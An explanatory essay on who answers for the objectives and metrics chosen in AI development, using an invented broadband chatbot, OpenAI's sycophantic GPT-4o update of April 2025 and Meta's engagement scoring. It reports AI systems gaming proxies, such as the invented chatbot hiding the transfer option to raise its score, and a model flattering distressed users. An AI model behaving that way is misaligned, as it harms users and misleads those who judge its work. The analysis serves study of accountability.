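# Who is accountable for the choice of objectives and metrics in applied AI development

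## Which choices are at issue, and what it means to answer for them

Applied AI development turns machine-learning methods into products that people use. Developers choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers and a score, then run a training procedure that uses data to change the numbers until the score is good. Although nobody writes out the system's responses in advance, people decide what the score rewards, how to judge the result and when it is good enough to release. Accountability concerns who makes those decisions and who has to answer for them when they turn out badly.

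*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, counts the choice of metrics and the setting of objectives among the human and organisational parts of an AI system, along with review, approval and procurement. (AUC is a standard measure of a model's performance.) People outside a company can easily mistake decisions about metrics and objectives for technical detail.

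### Five decisions behind one chatbot

Suppose a broadband company wants a chatbot to handle customers' questions about bills and faults. The first decision is the business goal, which executives usually set. The chief operating officer wants a cheaper call centre and tells the head of customer service to cut the cost of each enquiry by 30% within a year. This target is an objective, a word that covers both what managers tell a team to achieve and what developers train a system to maximise.

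*Setting and Measuring Goals*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning products, distinguishes the goals of the organisation (almost always to make money, unless it is a charity), the product, its users and the model. These goals can conflict. The chapter's example is a legal chatbot that law firms license in the hope of attracting clients. A more capable model would answer more questions itself, which would help people looking for advice but send fewer paying clients to the firms. A merely adequate model may therefore be better for the company that makes the chatbot. Whoever ranks these goals makes an important decision before any engineer starts work.

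The next choice is the training target, which product managers and engineers usually set together. At the broadband company, they could train the chatbot to imitate the best human agents. They could also tune it with a reward signal, a score that developers give the model's outputs during training to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score could be based on the customer's star rating or on whether the conversation ended without a transfer to staff, which fits the cost target and is already logged.

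Engineers tend to have most say over the third decision, the tests before release. These tests produce evaluation metrics, the numbers people use to judge a system. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers train many versions, pick the "best" by a metric they have adopted, and repeat this until a version passes a threshold they have also set. Our engineers might use 2,000 old enquiries and a pass mark of 90%. The decision also covers whether those enquiries include any from customers in debt or customers who write poor English.

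Analysts and product managers then choose what to measure on live users, usually through an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and analysts compare their behaviour with that of the rest. Convenience strongly influences what they measure. *Setting and Measuring Goals* warns of the "streetlight effect", the habit of measuring what is easy to see, such as the number of messages a client exchanges with a bot, instead of whether the client was satisfied. A one-week trial will also miss an angry customer who rings back on day ten.

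The last decision is the rule for launching. A launch-blocking check is a test or review that can stop a release. Senior managers usually keep the decision right, which is the recognised authority to approve or veto. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power and targets that reward releases among the hazards of AI companies, and they doubt that a failed test is worth much where leaders routinely ship the product anyway. Their counter-example is site reliability engineering, the discipline by which large internet companies keep services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and new features are delayed when a service exceeds that limit. Leaders often keep an override, but using it is deliberately difficult and obliges them to hold a review afterwards. This is an easy case because outages hurt the company itself. Where safety conflicts with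 a firm's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that the commitment will have to come from outside, such as through regulation.

An engineer on this project therefore works within choices that other people made. She inherits the cost target, the deadline, the old chat logs and quite possibly a large model that another company trained for its own purposes. She can still object to a training target, design a harder test or write down what the test leaves out. She can delay the launch only if someone gave her that right.

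### When the score rises and the service gets worse

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. The broadband company cares, or should care, about whether problems get solved, but it measures the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff. The following figures, also invented, show three successive versions of the chatbot over 1,000 conversations each.

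| Version | Ended without staff (the score) | Solved by the chatbot | Passed to staff | Solved by staff | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 (40%) | 340 | 600 | 540 | 880 |
| Second | 600 (60%) | 540 | 400 | 360 | 900 |
| Third | 800 (80%) | 560 | 200 | 180 | 740 |

The proxy works between the first version and the second. The answers improve, fewer customers need a person, and the total number of solved problems rises. Developers then tune the third version on the score itself. Training now favours anything that keeps customers away from staff, and making the transfer option hard to find does that more easily than giving better answers. The score rises by 20 points, while 160 more customers in every thousand leave with their problem unsolved. The third version still looks like a success in the company's accounts because staff handle half as many conversations.

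Managers know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which *Setting and Measuring Goals* quotes in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a company pays programmers for each bug they fix, some may plant bugs to fix. The chapter advises against using measures as incentives. That is sensible for staff but hard to follow when training a model, because a reward signal is a measure deliberately used as a target. Developers can still choose a better proxy, stop tuning sooner, or track a second metric that isn't used in training, such as the share of customers who return within two weeks with the same complaint.

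More data would not fix the third version. The chapter distinguishes noise, which tends to average out over many observations, from systematic error, which is the same each time and which statistics alone cannot reveal. A larger A/B test would only make the company more confident in the wrong winner. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT and a hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness are real cases of a proxy failing, and both are discussed later.

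### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the chatbot now tells a customer that she can leave her contract without a fee. She leaves, and the company bills her £200. In everyday speech, people use one word for several questions this raises.

An engineer whose job is to keep the chatbot's copy of the contract terms up to date is responsible for that task. The head of customer service, who approved the launch knowing that one answer in ten was wrong, is accountable for that decision because he has to explain it to the board. Moral blame is harder to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share: the person's actions helped to cause the outcome, the person knew or could have known what might follow, and the person was free to act otherwise. The engineer may escape blame if nobody told her that the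 terms had changed, though a manager who saw no need to tell her may still be to blame.

Liability is the legal duty to pay damages or suffer a penalty, and here it would probably fall on the company. It does not always depend on blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that strict liability makes a party compensate victims without proof of fault, and they favour placing it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Liability can also distract from the other senses. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people frequently conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook much that is useful in the idea of responsibility. For example, the company could refund the £200 without anyone explaining why one wrong answer in ten was acceptable.

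Much recent writing on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote in 2007 with the institutions of the European Union in mind. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a veto or a damaged career. The consequences need only be possible.

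This definition excludes much that is called accountability. If the broadband company publishes its test results, it has informed the public but has not yet answered to anyone, because no particular person has to examine what it discloses. If its reviewers send a critical memo to a head of product who is free to ignore it, she is not accountable to them. People give an account after the event, but those who expect questions adjust their conduct beforehand. Bovens had public bodies in mind, and his scheme fits private companies less well. A minister answers to a parliament, but the manager who launched the chatbot may answer only to the executive who set the cost target, and that executive has reason to be pleased with the result.

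### Many hands, and other ways for blame to disappear

Even a determined forum has to work out whom to question. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. He thought the two usual answers, blaming the person at the top and blaming the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to judge each person by what they caused and what they willed.

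Bovens compares four strategies for holding someone to account for an organisation's conduct. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, so it doesn't have to search for the individuals responsible. It can start with the highest official and leave that person to deal with subordinates. It can treat any member as answerable for the whole, which he finds hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution, as a medical tribunal judges a physician. He considers this individual strategy the fairest for imposing sanctions, but it requires the forum to know who did what, and organisations operate partly through what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

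Software companies' tools log changes to the code automatically, but Kroll and colleagues note that decisions about requirements and goals are recorded at best in improvised documents. An investigator at the broadband company could probably find out who changed a line of code in March, but might have to rely on somebody's memory of a meeting to learn who chose transfers to staff as the score and whether anyone objected.

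Many hands was also the first of four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. The others were treating "bugs" as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and the industry claiming strong ownership of its software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper, Nissenbaum and their co-authors later restated all four for machine learning and concluded that each is harder to get past there.

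More people now contribute to each system, because developers build on models and toolkits from other companies, which are themselves the work of many people. Developers can also attribute failures to statistical error as well as to bugs. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its makers can describe any missed tumour as one of the errors they expected, and if the system does worse than promised, they can call that a bug. This makes it easier to blame the computer, because the error rate looks like a property of the machine even though people chose the design and decided that the rate was tolerable. Vendors that own the systems cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to inspect them, and makers of robots and vehicles shift blame to the human user.

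Cooper and colleagues do not regard the barriers as inherent in software, and they have some evidence. Many researchers, who could have dismissed discriminatory outputs as another inevitable error, came to expect developers to find and correct them. This shows that a profession can change which excuses it accepts, though a research norm does not by itself give anyone the power to impose consequences on a company.

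### Does learning leave a gap?

A more radical doubt is whether anyone is responsible at all. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there is a growing "responsibility gap". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the more complex computer systems become, and the less people can directly control or intervene in their behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold people responsible for them. Blame requires control and knowledge, and both seem to be missing here, since no engineer wrote the sentence about leaving without a fee and perhaps none could have predicted it. In the same year, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed calling artificial agents themselves morally accountable, though not responsible, and dealing with bad ones by modifying or deleting them.

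The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied to views of this kind that computers do nothing without the people who design, test, install and instruct them, and that calling the machine a moral agent draws attention away from those people. She later extended the point to algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, arguing that the demand for algorithmic accountability focuses too narrowly on algorithms and their opacity, when accountability is a social practice.

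In the chatbot's case, the reply shifts the inquiry from the sentence to the decisions behind it. Somebody chose the score, somebody accepted a pass mark of 90%, and somebody released the system to customers who would act on what it told them. None of these choices required foreseeing a particular sentence. The reply does not close the gap completely, because some failures would escape any test a careful team could devise, and blame for those may be unfair. But as developers gain experience, fewer failures can honestly surprise them. The Stanford entry describes a programmer who released an early computer worm and lost control of it when it copied itself far faster than he expected. Whether he had been negligent was arguable then, but nobody would accept the excuse now. The duty to explain a decision also does not depend on being able to predict all its results.

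Four questions apply to the real decisions in the cases below: who chose the objective or measure, who knew its limits, who could have stopped the decision (by formal right or in practice), and who bore the consequences. The person who knew the limits may be junior to the person who made the choice. With the third version of the chatbot, for example, the manager gets credit for the savings, while the customers who gave up get nothing.

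## OpenAI's ChatGPT update of April 2025

ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot. It is built on large language models, programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text and that developers then train further to give useful answers. In the spring of 2025, most users got a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of this model on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that the chatbot had begun to flatter them absurdly, and OpenAI started to withdraw the new version on Monday 28 April.

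Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give answers that win approval even when they are false or bad for the user. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, cites a more serious exchange in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth".

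Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from two accounts. OpenAI published the first, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The second, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is a New York Times investigation from November. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly staff had seen the problem and on which numbers mattered.

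### How users' approval became part of the reward

To update a model, OpenAI starts with one that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt and several reward signals score them. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models' behaviour. Developers decide how much each signal counts.

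The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user tells the chatbot that she is about to put £20,000 of savings into a café and asks what it thinks. Reply A points out two gaps in her costs and suggests trying a market stall first. Reply B calls the idea brilliant and tells her to sign the lease. The primary reward scores the quality of each reply from 0 to 1, and the feedback reward scores how likely users are to press thumbs-up. The total is

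total = (1 − w) × primary + w × feedback

where w is the weight that developers give to feedback.

| Reply | Primary | Feedback | Total at w = 0 | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (candid) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| B (flattering) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The order reverses once w passes 0.375. The primary reward still rates the candid reply far higher, but it now counts for less in the total, so training will push the model towards replies like B. This can happen without anyone wanting the model to flatter users. A team that tried the new signal at a weight of 0.3 would find the candid reply ahead and might reasonably report that the change was safe. If a colleague's separate change then reduced the primary reward's influence a little further, the order would reverse.

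OpenAI's teams test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. The changes in the April candidate included fresher data and adjustments to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. This is a technical form of the problem of many hands, because every team could point to a good result for its own part. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation: the company had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

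Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, inferred in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had trained a second model to predict users' thumbs ratings and used its predictions as the reward. Such a predictor is easy to exploit, because a model can raise its score more readily by praising users than by giving better answers. Users who click the thumbs are also rating replies to their own prompts. Lambert quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply.

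Experiments suggest that people reward flattery. According to Georgetown Law, researchers at the rival company Anthropic found in 2023 that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They then ran two preregistered experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, comparing sycophantic replies with less flattering ones. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were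 more willing to use it again. The experiments measured stated intentions after brief contact, so they cannot show what months of use would do. But they do show that a company's measures of user-rated quality, trust and willingness to return could all rise while its model gave worse advice.

### Which reviews could stop the release

Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, and the clear winner was a version staff came to call HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

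OpenAI described its reviews in some detail, which few AI companies had done. The table adds what it reported about each one in April.

| Review | What it examined | Could it block a launch? | Result in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on stored test questions | OpenAI does not describe them as blocking | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who used it | No, they informed the decision | Some testers said it felt "slightly" off |
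| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; for the most advanced models, also severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | Yes | No failure reported |
| Tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception | Misbehaviour by the model itself | Rarely, since staff used them mainly to track progress | None reported |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | OpenAI does not describe them as blocking | Users liked it |

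The tests that could block a release therefore mostly covered misuse of the chatbot. A model could pass them all and still agree too readily with an honest but troubled user.

OpenAI's Model Spec forbade sycophancy, but the company's release process included no test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not reached the people who approved releases. A test would not have been hard to get. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone can download. When a company forbids a behaviour but doesn't measure it, its staff have only their impressions to rely on when the behaviour appears.

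### Why the warning lost

The impressions came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

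The disagreement matters because it affects what the decision-makers could have known. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, while the employees spoke months later, when the outcome was known. Both accounts may be partly true, since a tester who complains about gushing language is describing sycophancy even if nobody uses the word.

Even by OpenAI's own account, someone had to choose between the testers' judgment and the metrics. The company described the question as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, release was the default, and the testers had to justify a delay without a score or an agreed threshold. Nobody had decided in advance what to do if Model Behavior objected, whereas the site reliability teams described earlier agree on a limit before anything fails. OpenAI launched the model because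 of the positive signals from users who had tried it, and later called this "the wrong call".

Lambert thinks the choice came naturally to the people making it. Researchers build their careers on raising measurable scores, and he estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. A team with that many signals can easily come to believe that they cover everything that matters. He adds that slightly odd models are common and that testers often struggle to say what is wrong with one. This is a fair point in OpenAI's defence, since stopping a launch whenever a tester had a hunch would also stop many good launches.

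The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, however. Developers had trained HH partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test then measured, among other things, whether users gave it a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to win, so the test was unlikely to reveal whether the training had the wrong objective, even if it could confirm that the training had worked. The testers' opinion was one of the few pieces of evidence that did not depend on users' approval, which was a reason to give it more weight.

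The launch team could also have delayed HH for a few days while someone wrote 200 prompts containing bad plans or false beliefs and counted how often each version agreed with them. That would have turned a feeling into a number the team could weigh against its other metrics. A later section describes how unquantified warnings met similar trouble in NASA's launch reviews.

### Mistake or engagement strategy?

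In its account, OpenAI presents the episode as a mistake in training and testing. It mentions "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures but doesn't say which patterns or how much they counted. The employees were more specific, saying that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. It mattered to the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

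Turley had worked at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart. He told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial at the time because researchers did not see why it mattered. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company tracked usage because people who come back must find the product useful. People often do come back for that reason, but they also come back to things that flatter them.

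A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives some reason to doubt that users who return often are being served well. In late 2024 the researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, yet they would all count as successes if the measure were return rate. The study did not test sycophancy, and lonely or unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

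Lambert reported in May 2025 that many respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the change on purpose to increase engagement and reversed it only because of the reaction. He thought they were mistaking a simple error for malice. The people who train models' behaviour at several companies had told him that retaining users was not remotely on their minds, and heavier use also costs OpenAI money.

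His evidence and the employees' are compatible because they concern different decisions. Neither account shows that developers trained the model on return rates, and the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But when a company makes many versions and favours the one that brings people back, it selects for return visits even if no engineer intended to. Although the available evidence doesn't support the claim that OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT flatter people, it does support the claim that OpenAI chose HH partly because people returned to it, over the objection of the team whose job was to judge its character.

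### The version it went back to

To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, late on Sunday. Turley's teams met in an improvised war room on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

The company told users that they now had an earlier version "with more balanced responses". OpenAI had released this version, which staff called GG, in late March. GG was more balanced than HH, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

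The decision to restore GG received much less attention than the decision to launch HH and is harder to excuse. OpenAI had a vague warning and good numbers when it launched HH. By the time it restored GG, its chief executive had said publicly what was wrong with recent versions, and GG then became the default for hundreds of millions of people. HH had been fully available for about three days, so it cannot explain harm that built up over months.

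The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and journalists cannot find every case. After August 2025 OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill anyway. Earlier in the year, the company's investigators had searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for conversations like these.

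### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its account of 2 May the company undertook to treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This would have given Model Behavior's warning a formal place in the decision. OpenAI also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
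- give more weight to spot checks, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

Georgetown Law reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. GPT-5, which became the default model in August, provides better evidence of change. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. The MIT group found that it responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots. So OpenAI probably did change its training and testing,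 but this evidence doesn't show whether a behavioural objection can now stop a launch that the product team wants.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This target rewarded the same behaviour that had made HH look good, although a usage target does not by itself make a chatbot unsafe. (The next section covers the longer history of such targets at Facebook and Instagram.) In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and by late November customers could choose a "friendly" personality for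 the chatbot.

GPT-4o itself was hard to withdraw. OpenAI had meant to retire it when GPT-5 appeared, but users protested and Altman restored it for paying customers within days. The company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may be higher, since the Times had written of hundreds of millions of daily users. Some of those who remained compared losing the model to losing a companion. Their protests were sincere, and they show why a company cannot treat users' approval as proof that a product is good for them.

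### The lawsuits over ChatGPT's design

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that the company had designed a defective product and put profit ahead of children's safety. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blamed the boy's "misuse" of the chatbot and pointed to terms of service that forbid users to ask it for advice about suicide.

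More suits followed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026 so that judges could handle common questions together. By July there were about two dozen, and Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs, filed further suits in October. The group alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement by exploiting users' emotional vulnerabilities.

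States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight others filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. The manipulation allegation goes further than OpenAI's account or the Times investigation, and the states will have to prove it.

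One lawsuit challenges how OpenAI ranked its own rules. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her seizure medication, and that she died in February 2026 after following it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports the family's argument that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule users cannot override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. The family says this proves that OpenAI knew how to build a hard limit and chose not to build one for prescriptions. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, noted that it had since discontinued the model, and had not responded in court when the article appeared.

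The reported rulings in the OpenAI cases are procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue alongside a state suit over the mother's death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge was deciding whether the two cases overlapped too much. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

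OpenAI's liability depends heavily on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product, because makers of defective products can face strict liability. In November 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss 41 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, arguing that ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service, not a tangible product. The suits mainly concern OpenAI's failure to alert the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees reviewed the killer's account, saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

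Courts have given plaintiffs some encouragement in other cases. In a Florida case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge let claims of defective design proceed but left open whether the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* recounts that the parties then settled, so no court ruled on the merits. In March 2026 a jury found that design features of Meta's and YouTube's platforms had harmed a young woman, and both companies said they would appeal. *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits Against the AI* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that lawyers suing AI companies see the verdict as a sign of what juries may decide about chatbots.

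### The four questions

OpenAI's engineers added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and Turley's product team made return visits an important measure. It is less clear who approved the launch. Turley oversaw the update and Altman announced it, but OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model". Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who was accountable for authorising the release, and OpenAI has not publicly named anyone. The lawsuits may eventually reveal who approved it, because plaintiffs in American courts can demand internal documents before a trial.

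The Model Behavior team knew the most about HH's faults but could not say how serious they were. Others at the company had understood the general danger for years. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, had tested an earlier model's answers about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The people who approved the launch of HH knew that testers had doubts, and they knew much more about its faults by the time they restored GG.

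Whoever made the launch decision could have stopped HH, and presumably Altman could have too. The Model Behavior team could object but not veto the launch. Users forced OpenAI to withdraw HH within three days, mainly because its flattery was bad enough to be funny. GG, which flattered people less conspicuously, remained in use.

If the allegations are right, people who relied on the chatbot while they were unwell, and their families, suffered the worst consequences. OpenAI had an embarrassing week and now faces years of litigation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no penalty for any individual, and Turley was still running ChatGPT that October.

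## Engagement targets at Facebook and Instagram

By 2023, when OpenAI began to track how often people used ChatGPT, Facebook and Instagram had been setting usage targets for many years. Both belong to Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021. A whistleblower and several groups of plaintiffs have made so many of Meta's internal documents public that outsiders can often see who proposed a change, who objected and who decided.

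The documents concern two kinds of target for engagement, the industry's word for how much people use a product and what they do on it. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by how much interaction they were likely to cause. Instagram had figures for how many minutes a day people would spend on it, though Meta disputes that the later figures were goals.

### Why Facebook changed its measure

Facebook's central feature is the News Feed, where an algorithm orders posts from a user's friends, groups and chosen pages. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that product managers' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than talking to people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company called the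 new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz reported a second motive, which was staff's fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. The two motives are compatible, and one employee mentioned both in a training video, citing an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the commercial risk that people would abandon an app that was bad for them. In the company's tests that August, time spent fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved.

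MSI was a proxy that Facebook could check by asking users directly, and it did. According to one internal memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which supported the idea behind the measure. But data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought their feeds had got worse, so within months Facebook had a sign that something was wrong. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list further surveys in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, including one of a "holdout", a group that a company excludes from a change in order to measure its effect.

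### Which posts earned the points

Facebook gave one point for a like. A reaction (an emoji such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The company used the total to measure its success and arranged the News Feed to maximize this interaction.

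Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. One is a photograph of a neighbour's new baby, and the other accuses a local council candidate of taking bribes. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the multipliers.

| Post | Likes (1 point) | Reactions (5) | Reshares without text (5) | Significant comments (30) | Total responses | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 120 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 144 | 340 |
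| Accusation | 15 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 100 | 1,065 |

A family photograph gets more responses than an accusation against a candidate, but the accusation earns three times as many points because it starts an argument. A comment calling the candidate a crook earns as many points as one congratulating the parents. An algorithm that predicts these responses will show the accusation to more people.

Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. If each of the 20 reshares led to another two significant comments, those 40 comments would add 1,200 points at full weight. The people writing them might not know the person who made the accusation, so the formula could reward interaction between strangers as well as between friends and family.

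Facebook gave reactions five times the weight of a like because choosing an emoji took an extra step and so suggested a stronger response, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. An employee asked whether this would fill the News Feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Removing the points for anger would have solved only part of the problem. Even if all 40 reactions to the accusation were angry, removing their points would lower its score only to 865, because most of its points come from comments.

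Staff also tried to correct the ranking by halving the scores of posts that looked harmful. This worked for most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after halving.

### The warnings and the April 2020 decision

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a commercial interest, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists cited his complaint in a memo and concluded that their approach had caused "unhealthy side effects" in politics and news.

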